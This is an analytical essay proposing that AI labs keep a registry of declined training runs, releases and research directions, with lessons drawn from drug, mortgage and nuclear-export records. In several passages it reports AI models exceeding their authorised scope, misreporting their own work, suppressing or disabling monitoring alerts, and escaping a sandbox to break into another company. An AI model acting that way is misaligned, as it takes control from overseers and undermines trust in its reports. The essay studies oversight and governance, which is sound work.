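The European Medicines Agency has to publish its reasons for turning a drug down, while the FDA kept its reasons secret at the time of Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015), which contrasts the two. If a company withdraws its application before a formal decision, EU law requires it to give the agency its reasons. The agency publishes them along with any assessment it has already written, with commercial secrets removed. Without this rule, a company that expected to be refused could leave no public trace by withdrawing in time.

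*New drug submissions in Canada* counts 272 new drugs that the Canadian regulator considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. It approved 257. Companies withdrew their applications for 13 of the other 15, mostly after the regulator had found gaps in the data that would have prevented approval. Anyone can work out a rejection rate from these totals, but the regulator gave few details of what was wrong, so other companies could learn little from the failures.

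Neither version shows how a rejected drug would have affected the patients who never took it. If the company later runs a better trial, doctors learn more about the drug from that trial, not from the letter.

### Denied mortgages

The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 originally required lenders to report only the loans they made. In 1988 the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* used those figures to show that local banks lent about five times as often in white neighbourhoods as in black ones with similar incomes. The figures could not show whether the banks were turning black applicants away or few black residents were applying.

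In 1989 Congress extended the law to applications that lenders refused. For each application, a lender now reports the amount, the location, the applicant's race, sex and income, and whether the application ended in a loan, a denial or a withdrawal. Regulators use the data to decide which lenders to investigate, and they publish most of it. Smaller lenders are exempt. Since 2018 lenders have also had to report the reasons for denial and the applicant's credit score, although the public version omits the score.

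The new data immediately changed the argument over the gap in lending by showing that a lack of demand could not explain all of it. In 1990, lenders denied about 34% of black applicants for ordinary home-purchase loans, 21% of Hispanic applicants and 14% of white applicants.

The data still could not prove discrimination, because they left out much of what a lender considers, such as credit history and existing debts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore asked local lenders for these details on about 3,000 applications from 1990. Lenders had denied 28% of black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones, but adjusting for the extra information reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. A count of denials alone would therefore have been misleading. Critics attributed the remaining gap to errors in the data and factors that were still missing, and economists argued about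 the result for years.

Some economists proposed looking at repayment instead, but default rates can hide a double standard. The economists argued that if lenders held black applicants to a higher standard, black borrowers should default less often than white ones. Suppose, however, that a lender accepts white applicants with a default risk of up to 10% but black applicants only up to 6%. If most of the white borrowers have a risk of about 2% and most of the black borrowers about 5%, the black borrowers will default more often despite facing the stricter test. To detect the double standard, we would have to know how the black applicants with risks between 6% and 10% would have repaid, but they have no repayment record because the lender turned them down.

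Mortgage data also leave out people who never apply. If a loan officer talks a customer out of applying, the lender's denial rate is lower than if it had rejected them. A lender that encourages everyone to apply may therefore have a higher denial rate than one that quietly discourages the people it doesn't want. The rate is only as reliable as the rule for when an application begins. Drug trial registries have a similar weakness, since a company doesn't have to register a trial it planned but dropped before enrolling anybody.

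### Notices of refused nuclear exports

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. In 1992 they agreed on rules for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated, contains the group's latest account of how it works.

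The procedure for a refused dual-use export is roughly as follows:

1. A company asks its government for a licence to sell a controlled item abroad.
2. The government refuses and notifies the other members through a shared electronic system.
3. If the buyer then tries a company in another member country, that government can see the notice.
4. The second government undertakes not to approve the sale without first consulting the one that refused.

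The second government can still approve the export, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines aren't legally binding and each member makes its own licensing decisions. But the guidelines, which the IAEA reproduced in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), list an earlier refusal to the same buyer among the factors that governments should consider. The group also urges restraint with the most sensitive nuclear exports to a country where several governments have refusals in force against local organisations.

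This arrangement deals with the unilateralist's curse, since a buyer who wants parts for a weapon needs only one overoptimistic supplier. With five suppliers and an independent 10% chance of error at each, the chance that at least one approves the sale is 41%, the same as for five labs with those odds. If a notice from the first supplier halves the chance of error at each of the other four, the overall chance falls to

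$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.95^4 \approx 27\%$$

We don't know how large the effect is. The best public evidence dates from 2002, in a report by the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. *Nonproliferation* examined the Nuclear Suppliers Group and three similar groups that control missile technology, chemical and biological materials, and conventional arms. Experts credited the groups with delaying several countries' weapons programmes, but the GAO noted that governments were using other tools at the same time, so the groups did not deserve all the credit.

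The GAO also found large gaps in the records. Depending on the group, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported a refusal, and three countries accounted for 66% of the 951 notices across all four groups. Some members may have had nothing to refuse, but several governments, including those of Australia, France and Japan, discouraged companies from applying when they expected to say no. This left no formal refusal to report, so other members weren't warned that a suspicious buyer was looking for the item. The United States had failed to report 27 refusals to the chemical and biological group, and argued that it didn't have to because it had refused those licences for other reasons.

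Speed matters too, because a refused buyer can go straight to another supplier. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took an average of 2 days to pass on a notice of a refusal through its electronic system, while the missile group, which used paper, took up to 30 days. US officials could also search the electronic notices for signs that a country was trying one supplier after another. When the GAO asked for similar records from the two groups that used paper, it waited six months.

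The most serious weakness was that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group shared their refusals but not their approvals. If one government refused a sale and another allowed it without consulting, the first might never find out. In May 2002 the United States proposed that members report approvals too, but others worried about revealing commercial information. One US official told the GAO that reporting approvals wasn't necessary because members policed themselves and trusted each other. That may have been true, but nobody could have checked it from the refusal notices.

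Governments that consult each other's refusals can also spread a mistake, as labs can when they share results. If the first government wrongly suspects an honest factory, its notice may lead four others to refuse. The group says almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside international inspection, which suggests such mistakes are uncommon. But the notices are confidential, and they record only what a government feared, so other governments can't learn from them what the buyer would have done with the goods.

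## What a registry of declined AI decisions would contain and could correct

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group share their refusals but not their approvals, so they can't compare the two. A registry of declined AI decisions would avoid that problem if labs opened an entry for each large training run, release or research direction they seriously considered, before anyone knew which ones they would decline. If a lab went ahead, the entry would say so and staff would later add what happened. If it declined, they would add any indirect evidence of what would have happened.

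No AI lab seems to run such a registry, though one could exist privately. No one seems to have published a detailed design either, but some proposals come close. Chappidi and Singh argue that studying abandoned projects can make a decision not to build an AI system "more visible and defensible". They distinguish non-development (never building a proposed system) from abandonment (stopping work on a system or ceasing to use it). A registry would cover both, except for systems that people had already used.

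Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose safety documentation for frontier AI based on liability rules in nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. They want to make it easier to verify labs' safety claims and to establish who is liable when harm occurs. Liability gives a lab little reason to document a model it never released, because that model has no victims who could sue. For research directions, the nearest working example of a registry is probably Marin's public list of experiments.

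### How it differs from existing records

| Record | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | Harm or controversy that has already occurred | Options dropped before they upset anybody |
| System card | Tests and safeguards for a released model | Models the lab shelved |
| Internal decision log | What the lab decided, and perhaps why | Usually forecasts and any later check on them |
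| Safety case | The argument that a system is safe enough | Reasons unrelated to safety |
| Registry of declined decisions | What the lab knew, expected and decided, with later evidence | What would have happened |

A shelved model can easily fall outside a lab's normal safety reporting. OpenAI says its system cards cover "deployed AI systems", and its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models it has deployed externally and, for certain risks, to some it uses internally.

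People are most likely to confuse a registry entry with a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four components:

- Objectives, such as keeping the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million.
- Arguments that the system meets the objectives.
- Evidence for those arguments, such as test results.
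- The scope within which the arguments hold, including who can use the system and with what safeguards.

Reviewers of a safety case assume that the system is unsafe unless the case convinces them otherwise. That is a sensible rule for approving a release, but a failed safety case doesn't show that the model was dangerous, because the developer may have had too little evidence. A registry entry wouldn't have to prove that the model was safe or dangerous.

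*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI researchers for treating safety cases mainly as documents about deployment. It notes that aerospace engineers judge a system's safety by the design decisions made throughout its development as well as by tests, and keep the safety case up to date until the system goes out of service. A registry could help by showing which designs a lab rejected and why. But it could also become what the paper calls "paper safety", in which the document is a formality, as it would if staff filled in old entries from memory once a quarter.

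### What goes into an entry

The lab would first need a rule for when to open an entry. For example, it could open one when a proposed training run would use more than 1% of the lab's yearly compute, when a model gets a planned launch date, or when a research direction has occupied a team for three months. The lab should tie these thresholds to something staff already record, so that an auditor could compare the entries with chip schedules and launch calendars and find options that were never entered.

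An entry would develop like this:

1. Staff describe the option and the realistic alternatives. For a finished model, these might include a delay or a release to selected users.
2. They attach the evidence available at the time and note its weaknesses, such as a badly tuned pilot or a test that the model recognised.
3. Each assessor writes down a forecast with a probability and a date before discussing the option with the others.
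4. The decision-makers record what they decided, with separate entries for safety, cost and performance.
5. If they decline the option, they say what would make them reconsider it.
6. On dates fixed in advance, somebody returns to the entry and adds any new evidence.

The decision-makers should also record whether each reason would have been enough by itself. Suppose a lab shelves a model that failed an honesty test and was expensive to run, and cheaper chips arrive a year later. If the entry lists only "safety and cost", a new team can't tell whether the honesty result would still rule the model out. Chappidi and Singh's six categories would be a reasonable starting list of reasons, but a lab would have to divide the safety ones more finely, preferably by individual test.

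Conditions for reopening need to be specific enough to check. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Nobody could tell from that description when the safeguards were strong enough. A clearer condition would be that outside testers fail to escape the test environment in 200 attempts. A fixed review date is also useful, because some conditions are never met and people forget the entry.

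Opening entries in advance also stops a lab from choosing which refusals to record. Suppose a lab considers 20 models and declines 4, of which 2 failed safety tests, 1 cost too much and 1 performed badly. If it writes entries only after deciding, it can record the 2 safety refusals and appear to decline models purely out of caution. If it has already opened 20 numbered entries, it has to account for the other 2 or leave an obvious gap.

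Opening an entry before the decision also preserves the original forecasts. If a rival's model later causes trouble, staff may sincerely but wrongly remember expecting trouble from the model their own lab declined. Drug researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance for much the same reason. The lab could still cheat by never opening an entry for an option it expected to decline, just as some governments discouraged export applications they planned to refuse. Comparing the registry with chip schedules would reveal some of these omissions, but not an idea that a manager rejected in conversation.

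### A sample entry for GPT-6.1 Astra

Public sources can fill in part of an entry for the model that OpenAI shelved in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, quotes Saachi Jain as saying that the model had improved on "model laziness", so poor performance doesn't seem to have been why OpenAI shelved it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a baseline from a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it had in public use, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

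| Field | What is public | What only OpenAI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Option | Release in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 | The exact version and when its review began |
| Alternatives | No public list | Whether OpenAI considered a restricted release or extra instructions in Codex |
| Evidence at the time | Less "laziness", but worse at staying within scope and reporting its work | Scores, pass marks and results from internal use |
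| Decision and date | Not released; confirmed on 28 September | Who decided, who disagreed and why |
| Reason | Safety | Whether cost or publicity also mattered, and whether safety alone was enough |
| Forecast | None published | The probability of serious harm after release, by a stated date |
| Conditions for reopening | None published; OpenAI planned to reuse the base model | The scores that a revised version would need |
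| Follow-up | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November | GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests; whether OpenAI kept the finished model |

The missing scores are the most serious gap. GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor scored 0% on the scope test, which is the best possible result, so Astra could only match it or do worse. A score of 2% would call for a different judgement from a score of 40%.

OpenAI already has a format for much of the evidence field. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on deception in coding, behaviour with a broken search tool, and outside testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies AI misalignment. OpenAI could publish the shelved model's results under the same headings, leaving out anything that would help attackers.

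The follow-up field can be hard to complete. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had deployed externally to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. That statement covers only deployed models, so GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, may also have reached that level. If it did, OpenAI would have had another safety question to settle before releasing it, and GPT-6.2 Astra would be a closer comparison. If it didn't, GPT-6.2 Astra's record tells us even less about the shelved model.

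This sample also lacks the main benefit of a registry because it describes the decision after the event. OpenAI's assessors may have written forecasts in September, but hindsight would affect any they wrote now.

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose an assessor gives a 30% chance that releasing a model will lead to serious harm within a year. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, where a lower score is better:

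$$\text{score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability, and $o$ is 1 if serious harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The 30% forecast scores $0.3^2 = 0.09$ if no serious harm occurs and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it does. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

This rule rewards people for writing down what they believe. If an assessor really thinks the probability is $q$ but writes $p$, the score they should expect is

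$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. An assessor who believes 30% and writes 30% expects a score of 0.21. If they write 10% to please an impatient manager, they expect 0.25.

One result is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose the true chance of harm is 30%, and one assessor forecasts 30% while a colleague forecasts 10%. The colleague will score better whenever no harm occurs, which is 70% of the time. After 20 similar, independent cases, the first assessor would have about a 76% chance of being ahead and a 13% chance of being tied. Few labs will release 20 similar models under one team of assessors, so scores for release decisions will remain rough. Scores for small training experiments could become useful within months.

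A bigger problem is that the lab can score a forecast about release only if it releases the model. Suppose Ana and Ben assess the same 20 models. Ana gives each model a 30% chance of causing serious harm if released, and Ben gives each 15%. The lab releases 12, and 2 of them cause serious harm. It declines to release the other 8, of which 4 would have caused serious harm.

| | Ana (30%) | Ben (15%) |
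|---|---|---|
| Average score on the 12 released models | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Average score if all 20 outcomes were visible | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Ana's forecasts were exactly right on average, but Ben looks better on the record because the lab had used other knowledge to decline the more dangerous models, so the released ones were safer than the full set. If the lab promotes Ben or lowers everybody's forecasts, its assessments will get worse.

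Entries for declined options therefore need some forecasts that the lab can check without going ahead. An assessor might give a 70% chance that a revised version will pass the same honesty test by the end of the year, or a 15% chance that a properly tuned retest will reverse a pilot's result. Checking these forecasts tests the assessor's judgement on related questions, though someone good at predicting retests may still be bad at predicting what criminals would do with a model.

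The retested options would also be a selected group. In the earlier example of 75 rejected research directions, 3 were good, and 2 of those were among the 15 with badly tuned pilots. If a lab retested only those 15 and made no errors in the retests, it would find that 13% of the rejections were mistaken, compared with 4% of all 75. Each entry should therefore include the lab's reason for retesting that option. To estimate its overall error rate, a lab also has to retest a few randomly chosen rejections, even though that is an inefficient way to find good ideas.

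### The argument for a registry

The case for a registry depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

1. *Labs face similar options again.* This is well supported. OpenAI planned to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, as Jackson reported, and labs often retry old research ideas.
2. *By then, they have lost some of what they knew.* This is likely for a small research direction whose team has moved on. It is less likely for a prominent release decision, which plenty of people will remember and which probably left a long trail of documents.
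3. *Notes made before a decision are more reliable than later accounts.* Drug trials offer some support, since comparing published papers with registry entries has revealed many discrepancies. Nobody seems to have tested this at an AI lab.
4. *Staff will write down what they really think.* This depends on how the lab treats them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies after it fired them in October 2026, wrote that communications around their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang had helped to lead OpenAI's safety cases programme. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, assessors who fear for their jobs will write forecasts that nobody can hold against them.
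5. *Somebody will consult the entries and act on them.* This is the least certain claim. A busy team may never look, or may treat an old rejection as final and so make a mistaken rejection last longer.

A sceptic could also ask why labs don't already keep such registries if they are so useful. One reason is that the staff who make a decision have to write the entry and risk a bad score, while the people who benefit may be a later team, another lab or the public. But some labs may have considered the idea and judged, perhaps correctly, that their ordinary records were good enough.

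A registry would help most with unrecorded outcomes. In the earlier example of 20 models, testers had seen what two of the declined models did, but the lab had no place to record it. Including those observations could have raised the estimated harm rate from 15% to about 20%.

The registry could also correct for labs' failure to share outcomes, but only if outsiders can see the relevant parts, such as a failed pilot's raw results or the number of options the lab declined.

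A registry can only prompt someone to collect proxy evidence for estimating what would have happened if the lab had gone ahead. An entry might lead the lab to retest a research direction, run a shelved model through a simulation of real tasks, or revisit the decision when a rival releases something similar.

### OpenAI's safety documents for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning already contain several parts of a registry. OpenAI calls them initial guidelines and is working on a framework to codify them. The procedure before a run starts or continues is as follows, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines:

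1. The training team prepares a safety case covering the model's alignment training, the restricted environment in which it runs and the monitoring of its behaviour.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders review the documents, including a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

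The dissent report is the most valuable part for learning from the decision later. It records objections that might otherwise have gone unrecorded after a meeting, and its writer is outside the team that wants to go ahead. OpenAI would learn more from the report if it also asked the writer for a few forecasts, each with a probability and a date.

Good records of refusals matter more when any one reviewer can veto a run. Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of vetoing a dangerous run and a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a sound one. All three would miss a dangerous run 2.7% of the time, but at least one would veto a sound run 27% of the time. That may be a good trade when the danger is severe, but the lab will wrongly reject more runs and seldom discover those mistakes. In practice, the reviewers' judgments would probably agree more often than if they were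 independent, which would reduce both the protection and the unnecessary vetoes.

A vetoed run would leave a safety case, a dissent report and the team's reply, which together make up nearly a full registry entry. But a run that managers dropped before anyone started the safety case would leave none of these. The guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to abandoned research directions or to release decisions like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra.

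Other parts of the guidelines would help with later investigation. 卜 reports that OpenAI wants to keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions during reinforcement learning, tests and internal use. After a serious misalignment incident, researchers should look for the cause with targeted experiments, such as repeating part of the training with one element removed. OpenAI says it will publish the findings when the investigation ends. That commitment applies only after an incident, so it would not lead the company to publish anything about a run it quietly declined.

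凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models' work. A registry should have a field for these uses, because a shelved model can still influence the ones that replace it. For example, if GPT-6.1 Astra graded some of the training exercises for GPT-6.2 Astra, faults in its judgement could have carried over, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it did the grading.

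The guidelines make senior leaders responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and include this in their performance reviews. That should encourage leaders to take risks seriously, but it may also encourage them to veto doubtful runs, because an incident could damage their careers and a mistaken veto almost certainly won't. Scoring their forecasts on both approved and declined runs would slightly offset the incentive to veto.

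### Anthropic's commitment to preserve models

A lab can retest a shelved model only if it has kept the weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models deployed for "significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's reasons include the value of studying past models and the possibility, which the company considers speculative, that models have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

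The commitment doesn't mention shelved models. It would cover one that Anthropic's staff had used widely before the company decided against releasing it, but not one that failed its tests before internal use, although later researchers might have the most to learn from that kind. Anthropic doesn't define "significant", so a model that 50 people used for a fortnight might or might not qualify. The part about internal use applies from November 2025 onward, so it also seems to exclude the Claude model that Anthropic held back in 2022. Anthropic may have kept such models anyway.

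Extending the promise to shelved models would probably cost little. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anthropic calls preserving weights a low-cost step. Keeping models available for people to use is the expensive part, and its cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. A better reason to hesitate is that someone could steal a stored model that the lab had judged too dangerous to release.

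Anthropic also promises to write a report when it retires a model and to interview the model about its development and use. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process. A shelved model is never retired, so it doesn't go through this process. The lab could write a similar report when it declines a release, while the people who tested the model are still at the lab and the tools it used still work.

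## Who should see the registry, and what disclosure would cost

A lab could keep private its registry of the options it decided against, share it with other labs, show it to a regulator or an independent evaluator, or publish it. Wider access reveals more of the unshared outcomes that did occur, but it can't show what would have happened if someone had pursued an untried option.

### Four levels of access

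| Who can read the entries | What this corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of one lab | Later teams can find results and doubts that would otherwise have gone unrecorded | Nobody outside can use the entries or check that the list is complete |
| Other labs | Rivals can avoid a failed method or hear of a danger early | Regulators and the public see nothing, and labs may copy each other's mistakes |
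| A regulator or independent evaluator | Somebody outside can count the refusals and examine the reasons | Everyone else has to trust that person's judgement |
| The public | Any researcher can check the reasoning or reuse the results | Staff have the most reason to write cautiously, and labs will still remove secrets |

Sharing the registry only within the lab has the fewest drawbacks, and it is probably enough for most small research directions, since the people most likely to retry a method work there.

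Sharing among labs may be the hardest kind of disclosure to arrange. Ajeya Cotra worked on an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is very hard "socially and legally" to share detailed information privately with competitors, and that attempts to exchange evidence privately between labs have run into difficulty. Researchers at one lab mostly learn about another from its papers, system cards and risk reports, which seldom contain enough detail for them to copy a safety method.

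Cotra therefore wants labs and evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would gain less than lab employees from faster development, so they might strike a different balance between speed and safety. Readers could also tell careful evaluators from those who favor the lab. But Cotra is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, so the argument is strong for a model that a lab shelved because it misbehaved, and much weaker for a training method that only wasted computing power.

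### What the law requires for unreleased models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model". Making a model available to a third party counts as deploying it, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A lab could therefore let METR test a model and then shelve it without having to publish a report.

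The law requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The summaries might include a shelved model that staff had used, but they might omit one shelved for misreporting its own work, because that fault may not threaten harm on such a scale. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't request them.

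Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law's text is a little broader, since it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception greatly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in qualified.

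SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could apply to a lab's public explanation of a refusal. A lab might break the rule if it cited catastrophic risk as its reason for shelving a model when the actual reason was expense, but it doesn't have to give any explanation.

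In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code ties its main document, the Safety and Security Model Report, to placing a model on the market. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that EU disclosures go directly to regulators, whereas California's go on the developer's website. The AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation. The Commission may therefore hear of a model before its developer decides whether to release it, but the notice doesn't record that decision.

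OpenAI wrote its 2026 governance framework to satisfy both sets of rules. The framework covers released models but only some internal ones. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents why, including foreseeable conditions that would undermine the judgement. At least every six months, it also considers whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. These duties are close to what a registry would require, but the framework doesn't extend them to models that OpenAI rejects.

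New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much like California's law, it requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a model and a safety framework that covers internal use (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but the final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, which may let it ask about shelved models.

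None of these rules seems to require a lab to record that it decided against a release, let alone that it dropped a research direction. For example, OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without publishing any test scores.

### Dead ends as trade secrets

Rivals can use a list of failed experiments to avoid spending money on the same failures. Suppose five labs each have 10 failed pilots a year, at $1 million a pilot, and without shared results each lab would repeat a quarter of the other labs' 40 failures. Pooling their results would save each lab 10 pilots, or $10 million, a year.

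The pool may still collapse, because a lab that reads the other entries and hides its own saves the same $10 million without helping its rivals. A lab far ahead of the others would also give more than it got. If it would have repeated only 1 in 20 of their failures, joining would save it $2 million, while its own 10 failures would save the other four labs $10 million in total.

Elon Musk's company xAI has also fought compulsory disclosure in court, suing over a separate California law that requires AI developers to reveal information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that such data are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A lab could make much the same argument about its failed experiments.

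In most industries, the public would gain if companies stopped repeating each other's failures. In AI, the five labs would probably spend their $50 million on other experiments, which anyone who thinks the field is already moving too fast would consider a drawback. Sharing only failures of safety methods would help, but even those could speed up development, because a lab with better monitoring may feel able to start a riskier training run sooner.

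### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows this objection in practice. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data but kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It was also free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

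That reason is plausible, since rivals could use details of how a lab speeds up its research. But the same redactions could hide something embarrassing, and readers have to rely on METR's account of what is missing. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what was redacted. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is where a second opinion would be most useful, but outsiders can't offer one without seeing the evidence.

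Private access still let evaluators correct the public account. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

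Other assessments have needed much less redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Evidence of misbehaviour may reveal less about a lab's commercial secrets than evidence about how fast its research is going. If so, a lab could publish more of an entry about a shelved model than of one about a training method.

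### Refusals that reveal a danger

An entry could also help criminals. If a lab writes that it shelved a model because the model found a way into a particular brand of router, attackers will know where to look. The lab can publish a broader reason, such as "failed a hacking test", and give the details privately to the manufacturer. Security researchers already hold back the details of a flaw in a similar way until a fix is available.

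Disclosing even the broad reason shows rivals that a model can do the task, which may encourage them to build one, and shows thieves which lab has a file worth stealing. This adds little risk for most hacking abilities, because labs already announce them. For a new route to a biological weapon, even the category might reveal too much, and the lab should probably show the entry only to a few cleared officials. SB 53 allows redactions for public safety and national security in the documents it requires, so a registry law could use the same exceptions.

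### Written doubts in court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", and The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him calling it one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the break-in.

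Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. He cites its report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Publishing this created legal risk for OpenAI, but saying nothing would not have been safe either, because Bonta also complains that a lack of transparency hides the true extent of the company's violations.

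Forecasts could be especially awkward to disclose. If an assessor had written in June that there was a 20% chance of an agent breaking into another company within a year, Bonta could use the entry to argue that OpenAI foresaw the attack. Assessors would therefore have a reason to write 2% instead, or to raise the risk by phone so that there is no written record.

The legal risk varies by entry. Deciding against something rarely harms anyone by itself. The riskier entries cover options that the lab approved over somebody's objections, and shelved models whose successors it released. If GPT-6.2 Astra did serious damage by exceeding its authority, the victims' lawyers would want to see everything OpenAI wrote about the same fault in GPT-6.1 Astra.

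Keeping the registry private offers limited protection, because investigators may subpoena it. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI about the break-in. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes a separate suit about ChatGPT's effects on users, in which Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. A record could help a lab answer such a charge if it showed that managers had read a warning and responded sensibly.

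### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff may fear their employer more than a court. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts of the October dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

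OpenAI didn't say what information was involved, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Each account points to a problem for a registry. A lab that couldn't punish leaks would be reluctant to let its staff work with an evaluator. But if employees can lose their jobs over a conversation they believed was part of their work, they will tell the evaluator as little as possible. A written list of the fields an evaluator may read, agreed in advance, would help with both problems.

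The law offers these employees little help. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, and most of the doubts in a registry would concern smaller problems.

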